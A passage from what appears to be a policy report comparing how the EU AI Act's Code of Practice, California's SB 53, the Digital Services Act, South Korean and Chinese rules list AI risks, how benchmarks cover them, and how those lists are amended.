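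xAI uses a game from OpenAI called MakeMeSay. The tested model has up to 15 turns to make another AI model say a secret word, without saying the word itself or letting the other model guess it. Grok 4.20 won 8 percent of its games against a small xAI model, compared with 13 percent for Grok 4. xAI calls the benchmark "particularly simple" and concludes from the poor result that Grok 4.20 doesn't pose significant risks from advanced persuasion. Failing an easy test is some evidence of weakness, but only if the test requires the right skill, and getting a chatbot to say a particular word has little to do with changing what millions of people believe.

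OpenAI's method is the least clear. In its compliance framework, OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control, but is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. None of the seven headline findings in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concerns manipulation. Headline findings tend to cover what changed most, so this is weak evidence that OpenAI didn't test for it.

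All these comparisons use public documents. Signatories' full reports to the AI Office are not public, and companies choose most of what goes into a system card. A new section in a card may mean that a company has started a test, or only that it has started publishing the results. Outsiders would need the full reports from before and after a change in the list to tell the difference.

### Testing for risks that nobody listed

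Companies' 2026 system cards report considerable testing for unlisted dangers, which suggests that lists do not lock in what companies test. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 for political even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of prompts from opposing points of view. It also tested for social bias, child safety, and responses to users with eating disorders, and it assessed the model's welfare. None of these is among the Code's four risks. xAI measures how readily Grok changes a correct answer when a user suggests a wrong one.

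Listing a risk changes what happens after the test. If a model reaches a manipulation tier, the company should already have decided, at least in broad terms, which safeguards the model needs. A bad score on social bias triggers no such safeguards unless the company has identified bias as a systemic risk. The company can also drop the bias test from its next card without breaking the Code. Leaving a risk off a list therefore doesn't prevent companies from testing for it, but makes it easier for them to stop.

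### How well public benchmarks cover the Code

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that developers use to compare models. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) measured how far common benchmarks cover the capabilities and tendencies in the Code. They reviewed public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks the companies used, then selected five. They added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam, for a total of 194,955 questions.

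Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions with the capabilities or tendencies each tested. The researchers then compared three AI models' labels with the experts' labels and chose the model that agreed most closely, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the full set. Its agreement with the experts, corrected for chance, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The Code doesn't specify which capabilities and tendencies contribute to which of its four risks, so the researchers made those links themselves.

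| Specified risk | Questions linked to it | Share of all questions | Questions on the most relevant capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on CBRN |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber capabilities |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | None on evading oversight, self-replication or AI research |

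The figure for manipulation is misleading. Nearly all of those questions are included because the researchers counted hallucination (stating false information as fact) and discriminatory bias as parts of manipulation. They also counted ordinary knowledge questions as tests of hallucination, since a model can get them wrong, but a model that gives the wrong date for a battle hasn't manipulated anyone. Only 0.3 percent of the questions directly concern manipulation, persuasion or deception.

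The totals are also a poor guide to what developers run. More than half of the questions come from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. The MMLU count of 115,700 appears to include about 100,000 practice questions meant for training, because the test itself has only about 14,000.

More importantly, the study offers little evidence about specialised safety tests. Prandi and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic used biology tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, but they left those tests out of their own analysis. They correctly found no questions on self-replication in the six benchmarks, but the UK AI Security Institute had been running self-replication tests since 2023. The researchers' main conclusion, that a company can't use these public benchmarks alone to show it has assessed the Code's risks, is more modest and holds up well.

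The study appeared in August 2025 and covers benchmarks that existed before the final Code, so it provides only a baseline. Measuring the Code's influence would require repeating the count with the tests companies use now.

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a 2026 audit by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent the cards were and whether outsiders could verify them, but not how much testing each risk domain received.

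### Public money for listed risks

A list can also affect testing by directing public money. In February 2026, SecureBio announced that the AI Office had chosen it to develop tests for biological threats (SecureBio, 2026). SecureBio belongs to a consortium, led by the research organisation FAR.AI, that won the first part of a tender called "Technical Assistance for AI Safety". The consortium will monitor how AI might widen access to CBRN weapons.

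This contract follows the Code's list closely and gives the AI Office a source of tests independent of developers. But SecureBio already had a contract with the American centre for biological tests, and major developers were already using its work. The money may strengthen a domain that already had fairly good testing, while newer subjects such as manipulation have fewer established tests to buy.

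### Why a listed risk can still be tested poorly

In October 2026, GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* identified three weaknesses in how developers assess biological risk. This should be one of the best-tested domains, because it has been on nearly every list from the start.

Companies' results are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. xAI reports multiple-choice test scores next to human scores, and admits that the human scores probably underestimate what specialists can do. An official who read both reports could not easily tell which model was more dangerous. xAI's "CBRN" tests cover only biology and chemistry, with no separate tests for radiological or nuclear dangers.

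Evaluations have mostly covered the standard public version of a model. Trusted access programmes, which give approved users a version with fewer restrictions, have been evaluated less consistently. Anthropic, for example, relaxes some biological safeguards in Mythos 5.1 for vetted life scientists. A test of the public version wouldn't show what could happen if someone stole an approved scientist's account.

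Regulators also have little information about how companies monitor biological risks and respond to worrying findings, both before and after release.

GovAI makes nine recommendations, including a standard format for reporting how much a model helps users and a named response for each capability threshold. Some would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code. GovAI belongs to the consortium that won the CBRN contract, so it has an interest in more of this work, but also a chance to put its advice into practice.

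A listed risk may also go untested because testers lack access to the model. Martino Lena points out that Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before its release.

Some models may fall outside the duty altogether. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) conclude that the developer of ESM3, a model biologists use to study and design proteins, should have to assess and reduce the risk of misuse, but the AI Act's wording leaves it unclear how far the rules on systemic risk apply to such a specialised model. If those rules don't apply, the Code's CBRN entry would require tests of a general chatbot with some knowledge of biology but not of a model built for biology.

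## Closed lists and open-ended duties to find risks

Lawmakers who want companies to assess AI risks can name the risks themselves or tell the companies to find them. This is a version of an old choice in legal theory between rules and standards. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court or official decides what a standard requires afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an "excessive" speed is a standard.

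A rule costs more to write than a standard, because lawmakers have to study the problem first, but less to use, because drivers, their lawyers and the judge don't each have to work out what "excessive" means. The better choice therefore depends partly on how often people will use the law. If F is the extra cost of writing a rule, n the number of times people apply it, and S and R the costs of each use under a standard and a rule, the rule is cheaper when n × (S − R) > F. Suppose a regulator would spend €3 million studying a danger and writing a precise entry for it, and the entry would cut the cost of working out what each assessment requires from €200,000 to €50,000. The entry would pay for itself after 20 assessments.

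Kaplow treats the amount of detail in a law as a separate choice. California's SB 53 leaves out cyberattacks that humans supervise. Legislators could fix that by adding detail to the law's list, but added detail would not cover a danger that nobody has thought of.

A closed list also leaves some terms open to interpretation. SB 53 specifies in advance which kinds of conduct count, but leaves courts to decide what "meaningful" human oversight is.

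### Risks that are rare, severe and new

A detailed rule can be better than a standard even for a disaster that hardly ever happens, because the rule's value depends on how often companies assess the risk. If ten developers each released four major models a year, they would assess the risk of an engineered pandemic 40 times a year, even if no pandemic ever occurred. At that rate, the €3 million entry would pay for itself in six months.

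A standard that is rarely applied also lacks the court decisions that would normally clarify what it requires. Drivers can learn what counts as "excessive" speed from thousands of earlier cases, but a developer has almost none to help it judge whether it has looked hard enough for new dangers.

When the possible harm is severe, there is reason not to wait for a court to decide what a developer should have tested for. The ruling would come too late for the victims, and the threat of damages deters less if they might exceed everything the company owns. Officials, however, can decide what a standard requires after a company has done its assessment but before anyone is hurt. The open-ended search for risks in the EU's Code of Practice is supposed to work this way, since the AI Office can challenge a developer's choice of risks. This depends on officials reading the reports closely and fairly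 quickly.

The novelty of a risk is a reason to leave the duty open-ended. A precise entry on a danger that nobody understands takes a lot of work to write and may turn out to be wrong. Developers usually know more about their own models than legislators do, although they also have more to gain from a short list.

This reasoning supports naming the dangers that many companies will have to assess repeatedly and adding some duty to look for others. It doesn't settle how demanding that duty should be.

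### Where four laws stand

| Law | What it names in advance | What it leaves open | Who fills the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Three kinds of conduct and a minimum harm | Which risks are "material", and the thresholds | Developers, then courts |
| EU AI Act, as applied by the Code | Four specified risks and five types of harm | Which other risks are systemic | Developers, then the AI Office |
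| EU Digital Services Act, Article 34 | Four broad categories | The particular risks and how to rate them | Platforms and auditors, then the Commission |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | No particular dangers | All of them | Developers and the science ministry |

Article 34 of the Digital Services Act applies only to the largest online platforms and search engines. They must assess "any systemic risks" from the design, working or use of their services, at least once a year and before they launch features likely to have a critical impact. The article names four categories:

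- illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights
- harm to civic discourse, elections or public security
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, or physical and mental well-being.

The act has no single definition of systemic risk, and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* describes the list as non-exhaustive. Each category is broad enough to cover many risks that legislators never mentioned. Platforms must consider how their recommendation, moderation and advertising systems affect these risks and take measures against the risks they find. Independent auditors check compliance every year. According to *Doing Audits Right?* (2025), platforms must correct any deficiencies the auditors find and document how they did so.

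South Korea's act is even more open-ended. According to a summary by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, organisations must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout an AI system's life, maintain a system for monitoring and responding to incidents, and send proof to the Minister of Science and ICT. The duty is narrower than this summary suggests. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, reports that the ministry linked the safety obligations to systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, which is practically California's threshold.

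IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* criticizes the Act for giving little detail about the scope of its obligations. The government supplies much of that detail. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft decree, draft notices on what to document and when to file it, and draft non-binding guidelines with checklists, examples and forms. In Kaplow's terms, the legislature passed a standard and the ministry has been turning parts of it into rules before companies act. The checklists could eventually work like a list of risks, because a company that had covered every item would see little reason to look for others.

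### The case for a closed list

With a closed list, a developer knows before training a model which dangers it will have to assess, so it can hire the right specialists and budget for the tests. This matters most to small companies, which can't afford a team of lawyers to guess what an official might later consider a risk. Closed lists offer less certainty than they seem to, because they also contain vague words, as the disputes over "meaningful" and "single incident" in SB 53 show. But they still have an advantage, because arguing over a few words costs less than arguing over every way a model might harm society.

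A shared list should also make results easier to compare. If one developer reports on economic security and another on mental health, an official can't tell which model is more dangerous. But experience with online platforms suggests that shared headings aren't enough. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (Watolla, 2026) compared how social media companies rated the severity of risks. Google used no scale, Snapchat used three levels, Pinterest used four, and LinkedIn, Meta, TikTok and X used five. Even for illegal content, a category the law names, the ratings were hard to compare. Pinterest gave the whole category a single rating, medium before safeguards and low after them. Facebook rated child sexual abuse material, hate speech and copyright infringement separately, at tiers 5, 4 and 2 before safeguards and all at tier 2 after them. To make such ratings comparable,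 a regulator would have to prescribe a method as well as a list.

Another argument for a short list is that testing is expensive. Few specialists can test a model for biological risks, and a month they spend on a speculative danger is a month they can't spend on a known one. The usual reply is that society suffers the harm from a missed danger, while the developer saves money by not looking. That reply is persuasive for an inexpensive search of the literature and incident reports, but less so for a full set of tests on every idea the search produces.

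Closed lists also limit what officials can demand. A duty to find "risks to society" could let a government press companies about whatever troubles it, including lawful political speech, but only a vote of the legislature can lengthen a statutory list. Supporters of open duties can answer that courts may review officials' decisions and that the AI Act's definition of systemic risk limits the search that the Code requires. A short list also does little to restrain a government that has other powers. The American scheme for access before release covers only cyber capabilities, but the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

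### The case for an open duty

Legislators can't list risks they haven't foreseen. The EU adopted the Digital Services Act in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, but the platforms' recent assessments cover generative AI, and this required no amendment to the act. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together national regulators, found that online marketplaces had reported realistic fake reviews written by AI at scale. Other services had reported that AI could help people groom children or make synthetic abuse images.

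Critics could fairly reply that these were new ways of causing harms already on the list, such as fraud and child abuse. A closed list can also cover new techniques. California's entry on weapons, for example, would cover a method of making nerve agents that chemists discover next year. The platforms' reports are therefore good evidence that broad categories stay useful as technology changes, but weaker evidence that companies will find a new kind of danger.

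An open duty also makes it harder for developers to avoid assessment through product design, because there is no list for a product's risks to fall outside. Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that asks its user to approve each action with a click. A cyberattack through that product would have a human supervisor, so the developer could argue that it fell outside SB 53, even though the clicks would hardly slow a criminal down. But companies seldom have reason to redesign a product to avoid a test, and criminals might automate the clicks, which would weaken the developer's argument. A developer is more likely to adjust its assessment, which is easy under an open duty too, because the developer decides which candidate risks to assess.

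An open-ended duty is harder to enforce than a closed list. An official can check whether a company tested for cyber offence but can't know whether its search found every important risk, so the official tends to check the paperwork. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, criticises the Korean act for "process-heavy reporting rather than performance-based oversight". But a regulator can set a performance target only for a danger it has named, so ITIF's alternative would need some kind of list.

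### Why finding a risk costs the finder

The Code gives developers a reason not to search very hard for risks. A developer must take every systemic risk it identifies through the whole assessment, from writing scenarios to justifying the remaining risk to the AI Office. It must also judge whether the model's overall risk is acceptable, and each risk it identifies adds to that total. If the overall risk is unacceptable, the developer must reduce it before going ahead.

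A hypothetical example illustrates how this affects a decision to search. Suppose a developer could spend €100,000 looking for a new danger, with a 10 percent chance of finding one. If it found one, it would spend €2 million assessing it and face a 20 percent chance that the result would delay the model's release, at a cost of €50 million. Finding a danger would therefore cost an expected €12 million. The expected cost of searching is €100,000 plus 10 percent of that, or €1.3 million, of which the search itself accounts for less than a tenth.

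Now suppose the danger would do €100 million of expected harm if it exists and nobody finds it, and the developer would bear €5 million of that in lawsuits and lost business. If finding the danger prevented all of the harm, the search would be worth €10 million to society but only €500,000 to the developer. After costs, society would gain €8.7 million and the developer would lose €800,000.

A penalty could close the gap if the developer in this example expected to pay an average of €8 million in fines for each danger it missed. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the AI Act's maximum fine of 3 percent of turnover is €300 million, so about a 3 percent chance of paying it would be enough. For a small company facing the alternative maximum of €15 million, the chance would have to be more than 50 percent. The actual chances may be lower, because the AI Office would first have to learn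 of the danger and then show that the company should have identified it.

The developer can also list a candidate risk and decide that it isn't systemic, which avoids nearly all the later costs. But this leaves a written record that the developer considered the danger and dismissed it, which would look bad after an accident. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer that nobody raise the danger at all.

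Several parts of the European Commission's Code reduce the problem. A developer can reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate, so most of the work on a new risk is done for the first model. The Code also encourages companies to share evaluation methods and infrastructure, and it allows looser acceptance criteria for risks outside the four specified ones. A developer must consider warnings from the AI Office and from bodies the office endorses for this purpose, such as the international network of testing institutes, so it can't easily ignore a widely known danger. The incentive not to look is strongest for dangers that only the developer could discover, from its own unpublished results. These are also the dangers that an open search would help most to find.

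The four specified risks avoid the problem because the developer must assess them whatever its search finds. California's closed list also avoids it, because a developer can study an unlisted danger without triggering any further duty under SB 53, though the law does not require it to do so.

### What Article 34 has produced

Online platforms have been assessing risks under Article 34 since 2023, and most outside reviews of the results are critical. Kroet (2025), in *Online platforms fail to assess risks in annual reports, study says*, reported that a coalition of civil society groups found the first reports inadequate. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* also found both the assessments and the independent audits inadequate, because they covered too little about how platform design contributes to risk and did not make clear what data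 and methods they used to reach their conclusions.

Later reports were better organised but not much more informative. In *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026), ECNL, a civil society organisation in The Hague, reviewed three rounds of reports from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. It found that most of the first reports had no separate section on fundamental rights, but by the third round all the platforms except YouTube had one. None of the reports covered every right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. TikTok gave a single rating, "medium", to its remaining risk for all the rights together.

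ECNL also checked the reports against the platforms' own statistics. In the first half of 2025, YouTube received 483,750 complaints about its moderation decisions and reversed 247,357 of them, just over half. People mostly appeal when they think they have a good case, so this doesn't mean that half of all its decisions were wrong. But a company looking seriously for risks to free expression would have tried to explain the figure, and ECNL found no such discussion in YouTube's assessment.

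In *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), two other advocacy groups, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe and the European Partnership for Democracy, examined how companies dealt with civic discourse and elections. They found no substantive progress between the companies' reports from late 2024 and those published a year later. They rated each company on four benchmarks. Meta was "weak" on three and "very weak" on whether outsiders could check that its safeguards worked. Google and LinkedIn did slightly better, with two ratings of "limited" each. The companies mostly blamed bad actors, such as those running disinformation campaigns, and treated their own ranking systems as neutral. A company that looks only for outside attackers is unlikely to find a risk that its own product creates.

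Watolla's comparison is the most direct evidence on open-ended duties. In the first two rounds, social media companies kept almost entirely to the four categories in Article 34, although the law allows others. Meta was the notable exception, adding a category for deceptive and misleading behaviour, but Watolla acknowledges that it largely overlaps with the existing ones. Other companies only divided the legal categories into smaller parts, such as terrorist content and hate speech.

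Regulators have done little to specify what the duty requires. The act requires the European Board for Digital Services to publish best practices for reducing risks, but in its July 2026 report, as in the previous one, the Board declines to call any practice "best" or even "good" and warns companies not to treat the report as guidance on compliance. The Board did add risks that platforms had missed, if several independent experts and civil society groups had corroborated them. (Watolla criticises the Board's first report for covering only harms that had already happened, but the sentence quoted in support says that the report does not give an overview of such harms.) In September 2026, *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026) still described methods for assessing systemic risks under the act as missing. Companies therefore face uncertainty, the main drawback of a standard, without yet getting the decisions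 that should gradually reduce it.

The Commission adopted its first decision against a company for breaking the risk assessment rules on 28 May 2026. It found that Temu, an online marketplace, had failed to diligently identify, analyse and assess the risk of illegal products on its platform. The decision shows that the Commission can enforce a duty to look for risks. But illegal content is the first category of risk listed in Article 34, so the case doesn't show whether the Commission could penalise a company for missing a danger that the law doesn't name.

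### How far this applies to AI developers

Some of these failings are less likely under the Code. Article 34 gives little detail on how to assess a risk, while the Code requires state-of-the-art evaluations, safety margins and, in most cases, outside testers. A developer that followed it couldn't rate a risk as "medium" without showing the AI Office how it reached that rating. The critics of the platforms' reports also campaign for stricter regulation, and several chose subjects that are hard to measure, such as free expression and civic discourse, since damage to public debate is much harder to define than success in a hacking test.

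However, the detailed requirements apply only after a developer has identified a risk. When identifying risks, developers have about as much discretion as platforms do. They are also tempted to stop at the named headings, perhaps more than platforms are, because a new risk can delay a model's release, while most platforms are assessing services that are already running. Developers also have less evidence to search before release, because a new model has no users yet, whereas YouTube could have learned something from nearly half a million complaints.

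South Korea's duty more closely resembles Article 34, but it lacks even that article's four categories to guide companies. Unless the ministry's guidelines supply categories, Korean reports could vary even more than the platforms' reports.

Outsiders will also find it harder to check AI developers' searches for new risks. ECNL and the other groups could criticise the platforms because the Digital Services Act requires companies to publish their assessments and audit reports. Under the Code, the full reports go to the AI Office and the public gets at most a summary. If a developer's search is superficial, the AI Office may be the only body outside the company able to notice.

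## How a risk domain is added or removed

Under an open-ended duty, companies can start testing for a new danger without any change in the law, whereas a closed list has to be amended before it covers one. The EU Code would also have to be amended to make a fifth risk compulsory for every signatory. A minister can drop a subject from a testing institute's mandate in a day, but adding a risk to the Code's list would probably take months and would need the agreement of the companies it binds.

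### Changing the Code's four risks

Under *Article 56* of the AI Act, the AI Office must encourage and facilitate the review and adaptation of codes of practice where appropriate, particularly as new standards emerge. Companies, campaigners and experts can argue for a change, but the article gives them no right to start one. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Code lists new technology, changes in the risks, and experience with the Act's rules as possible reasons for an update. The office will review the Code at least every two years, so the first review should come by about July 2027.

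The Act has no test for which risks belong among the specified ones. A new entry would have to fit the definition of systemic risk, but so does any systemic risk that a company identifies itself, so the definition can't determine which risks are specified. The second draft of the Code had practical criteria, such as whether anyone had shown that developers could assess the risk, but the chairs dropped them in March 2025. Someone who wants to put discrimination back on the compulsory list, or take manipulation off it, therefore has no published standard to cite.

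The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, would presumably assess whether a new text is adequate, as they did with the original. The experts finished the original Code on 10 July 2025, about a year after the process began, and the assessment took only about three more weeks. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* dates the finding of adequacy to 1 August.

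The Commission says it will then invite existing signatories to sign the updated Code, which they may leave at any time. Suppose the update required companies to assess the risk of discrimination and OpenAI refused to sign. It is unclear whether OpenAI could keep relying on the old version. If it couldn't, it would have to show by other means that it complied with the Act, and the Commission warns that such companies may receive more requests for information. This gives companies a reason to sign, but they also have some leverage, because the Code would be much less useful to the AI Office if several large developers left it.

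The chairs wanted the Commission to publish an updating procedure together with the Code. Their statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, proposed regular updates, for example every two years, that would take less work than the original nine months of drafting. It also proposed emergency updates that could take effect immediately in very rare cases. The Commission has committed to the two-year reviews but not to emergency updates, saying only that the AI Office may propose a streamlined process. Immediate updates are hard to reconcile with a voluntary text that each company has to sign.

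The Act as passed in 2024 also gave the Commission two ways to put such rules into binding EU law. It could approve a code through an implementing act, after a vote by a committee of national representatives, and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. It could also write common rules itself if nobody finished an adequate code by 2 August 2025, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains. The code was found adequate one day before that deadline. If the Commission had used either power, changing the list would probably have required another implementing act.

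The Commission has not announced a date for reviewing the four risks. The AI Office will hold an online workshop on embedded evaluations in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*. In these evaluations, independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's models, systems and staff. Participants may discuss which systemic risks suit this method, but not which risks should be compulsory to assess.

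The Act's Scientific Panel may consider that question first. In November 2026 the AI Office invited the panel's members to suggest topics for future work. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists the subjects of the panel's initial work, which include "socio-technical risks" as well as all four specified risks. The Commission doesn't define the term, which usually means harms that arise from how people and institutions use a technology. The panel's interest could eventually support adding a fifth risk to the list, but a discussion of its first projects is weak evidence that one will be added.

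### What guidance can change

The AI Office can change what any of the list's four entries requires without reopening the Code. Signatories accept in the recitals that they must read the safety chapter in line with any AI Office guidance on the Act. For example, the entry on cyber offence covers "large-scale sophisticated" attacks. If the office explained that an automated phishing campaign against 100,000 people counted as sophisticated, signatories would have to consider such campaigns when assessing the risk.

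Interpretation can add considerable detail to the Code. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which covers another part of the Code, examines who inside a company should be responsible for managing systemic risk. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and the purpose of the measures, and ends with recommendations and a checklist. Such a report probably has less authority than formal guidance, but officials could use the same method to work out, for instance, how many people make up a "large population" in the entry on manipulation.

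The European Commission has already taken this approach to AI agents. In preliminary comments, it points to several passages in the Code's appendices that cover a model's autonomy and its use as an agent, and says it will consider further strategies if necessary.

The AI Office also interprets the Code in meetings with signatories. Some companies' frameworks have "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company go further with a model than it otherwise would because a competitor has released one that may be unsafe. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that in July 2026 the office told signatories to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. A company that follows this advice might have to keep a safeguard it had planned to relax, even though the Code itself hasn't changed.

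Guidance can't contradict the text, so the office could not use it to delete loss of control or make assessing discrimination compulsory. But guidance is fast and needs no signatures, and the office can also use it to narrow an entry without attracting much attention. For example, if the office decided that a "large population" meant at least ten million people, a company could stop testing for campaigns aimed at a small country.

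### The AI Act's own lists

The Act has two lists of its own, which mainly concern particular uses of AI. Article 5 bans certain practices, and Annex III names high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, that are legal but subject to strict rules. Changing either list requires a more formal procedure than changing the Code.

Under Article 7 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can add a high-risk use through a delegated act, which changes certain parts of a law without a new legislative procedure. The use must belong to one of the eight areas in Annex III, such as employment or law enforcement, and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. After the Commission adopts a delegated act, the Parliament and the Council each have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three.

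The Commission cannot yet use a delegated act to change the uses listed in Annex III. The EU has postponed its rules on high-risk systems, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 7* gives 2 December 2027 as the date from which the article applies to those uses. The Commission also cannot use a delegated act to add a ninth area or a new prohibition, because both require legislation.

Article 112 requires the European Commission to consider once a year whether either list needs changing. It also requires a broader evaluation, which includes the eight areas, by 2 August 2028 and every four years after that.

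When considering a new prohibition, the European Commission asks whether a practice that undermines EU values or fundamental rights falls outside the existing bans, and whether other EU laws also fail to cover it. Its first yearly review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), applied these questions to the views of member states, 547 responses to a public consultation, and 3,791 incidents from a database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

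Most member states thought it was too early to change the list of prohibitions or the high-risk list. Just over 10 percent of consultation respondents proposed new prohibitions, and about 20 percent wanted changes to the high-risk list. Some of the apparent support for the existing lists comes from respondents who left these questions blank, because the Commission counted them as satisfied.

The incidents were also an imperfect guide. The database collects short summaries, mostly of news reports, from around the world, so dangers that get little press coverage would hardly appear in it, however much harm they do. The Commission found that almost half of the incidents fell outside the AI Act or came under other EU laws, and it examined about 30 percent, some 1,100, more closely.

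One member state suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or spread malware that could damage critical infrastructure. The Commission thought other laws covered the danger well enough but promised to keep monitoring it. Most chatbots that offer psychological support did not fit any listed high-risk use, but here too the Commission wanted to see how existing rules worked before proposing a change.

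The EU is still discussing companion chatbots. The Commission consulted member states about the high-risk list in Annex III of the AI Act in May and June 2025. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* reports that in November 2026 the AI Office asked the Forum to discuss AI companions or AI agents as possible subjects for its advice. By then, almost 18 months after the consultation, Annex III had not changed. In China, a regulation on companion services took effect within ten months of the country's first official warning about emotional dependence on them.

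### The ban on nudification apps

The EU added the ban on "nudification" apps much faster. These apps turn ordinary photographs of people into realistic sexual images without their consent. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Legislators put the ban into the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law the Commission had proposed mainly to simplify the AI Act and postpone some of its rules.

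| Date | Step | Days since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus | 0 |
| 20 May 2026 | The Commission's first yearly review identifies a possible gap | 182 |
| 8 July 2026 | The EU adopts the law | 231 |
| 24 July 2026 | The Official Journal publishes it | 247 |
| 27 July 2026 | The law enters into force | 250 |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban applies | 378 |

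The process took just over a year, and the ban took less time because legislators added it during the negotiations. The yearly review can't have prompted the ban, because the review came out only seven weeks before the EU adopted the law and used no incidents from after May 2025.

This case is probably a poor guide to how long other prohibitions would take. The Parliament and the Council needed to finish the Omnibus before the original rules on high-risk systems took effect on 2 August 2026, and they finished six days early. Few politicians wanted to defend nudification apps. A separate bill on a more disputed subject, such as political persuasion, could take much longer, as the AI Act took more than three years.

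Adding a danger also involved deciding exactly what companies had to prevent. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) bans providers from selling systems intended to make such material. It also bans them from selling a general image generator if people can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material with it and the provider has no adequate safeguards. The ban therefore gives makers of ordinary image generators a strong reason to test whether users can get round their filters.

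Testing whether a model can produce child sexual abuse material could itself break the law, because the tester might have to generate the material. The recitals protect legitimate red-teaming and evaluation where national law recognises a defence for them, so a developer would still have to check the law in each country where its testers work.

The ban did not add a fifth specified risk to the Code. A company that rules out sexual images as a risk in its open search must still comply with the ban, but it doesn't have to carry out the Code's full assessment of them.

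### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether the law still covers the right models and companies, but it doesn't have to review the definition of "catastrophic risk". For example, it could recommend replacing the 10^26 training-compute threshold without discussing cyberattacks that humans supervise.

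The department must consider federal and international thresholds and input from academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies. It then reports its recommendations to the legislature, but SB 53 does not let it change the definitions, which are part of the statute. Changing them would require a new bill, which both houses would have to pass and the governor could veto, as Newsom did with SB 1047.

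A California bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. Legislators can make an urgent bill effective immediately, but only with a two-thirds majority in each house. The change would apply only in California. New York and Illinois copied the definition into their own laws, so each would have to amend its own copy.

Legislators may also have trouble seeing what the definition misses. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly summaries of critical safety incidents. If criminals used a model to attack a hospital and supervised each step, the attack would probably not count as such an incident, so it would not appear in the summary. The EU's system should produce better evidence of unlisted dangers, because a developer's duty to report depends on how serious the harm is, not on whether the risk was listed.

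In New York, the new office within the state's financial regulator could issue a rule on what developers' reports must contain, or perhaps on what counts as "meaningful" human oversight. State agencies must normally publish a proposed rule and accept comments for at least 60 days, so issuing a rule should be quicker than passing a law.

The office probably could not add manipulation or discrimination to the list. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down broad restrictions on smoking because health officials had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. New York's legislators defined catastrophic risk by three kinds of conduct, and a developer could use the same argument against a rule that added a fourth. The office could more easily defend a rule that explains a word the legislators left vague.

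### Chinese standards and executive mandates

In China, companies, associations and individuals can propose a national standard. If the national standards authorities approve the project, a technical committee such as TC260 writes a draft and normally gives the public at least 60 days to comment. The authorities then publish the final text. Under the general rules, drafting should take no more than 18 months for a recommended standard or 24 months for a compulsory one.

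GB/T 45654, the standard that lists the 31 risks, roughly followed that schedule, taking effect about 18 months after the May 2024 draft. The authorities should review a standard at least every five years and can then keep, revise or withdraw it. They can also make small changes by publishing an amendment sheet. There is no special test for adding or removing one of the 31 risks.

Some risks can be added without revising the list. If China banned a new kind of content, the list's catch-all entry for other prohibited content would cover it immediately. That entry would not cover a danger that doesn't appear in a chatbot's answers, such as an agent escaping from its test environment.

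TC260 can revise its broader governance framework every year because the framework is only guidance.

The mandates of the American and British institutes are the easiest to change. In 2025, British ministers and the US commerce secretary changed them by announcement, without a public consultation or a vote. Developers can change their own voluntary lists, though SB 53 requires large developers to publish and justify material changes to the frameworks it covers.

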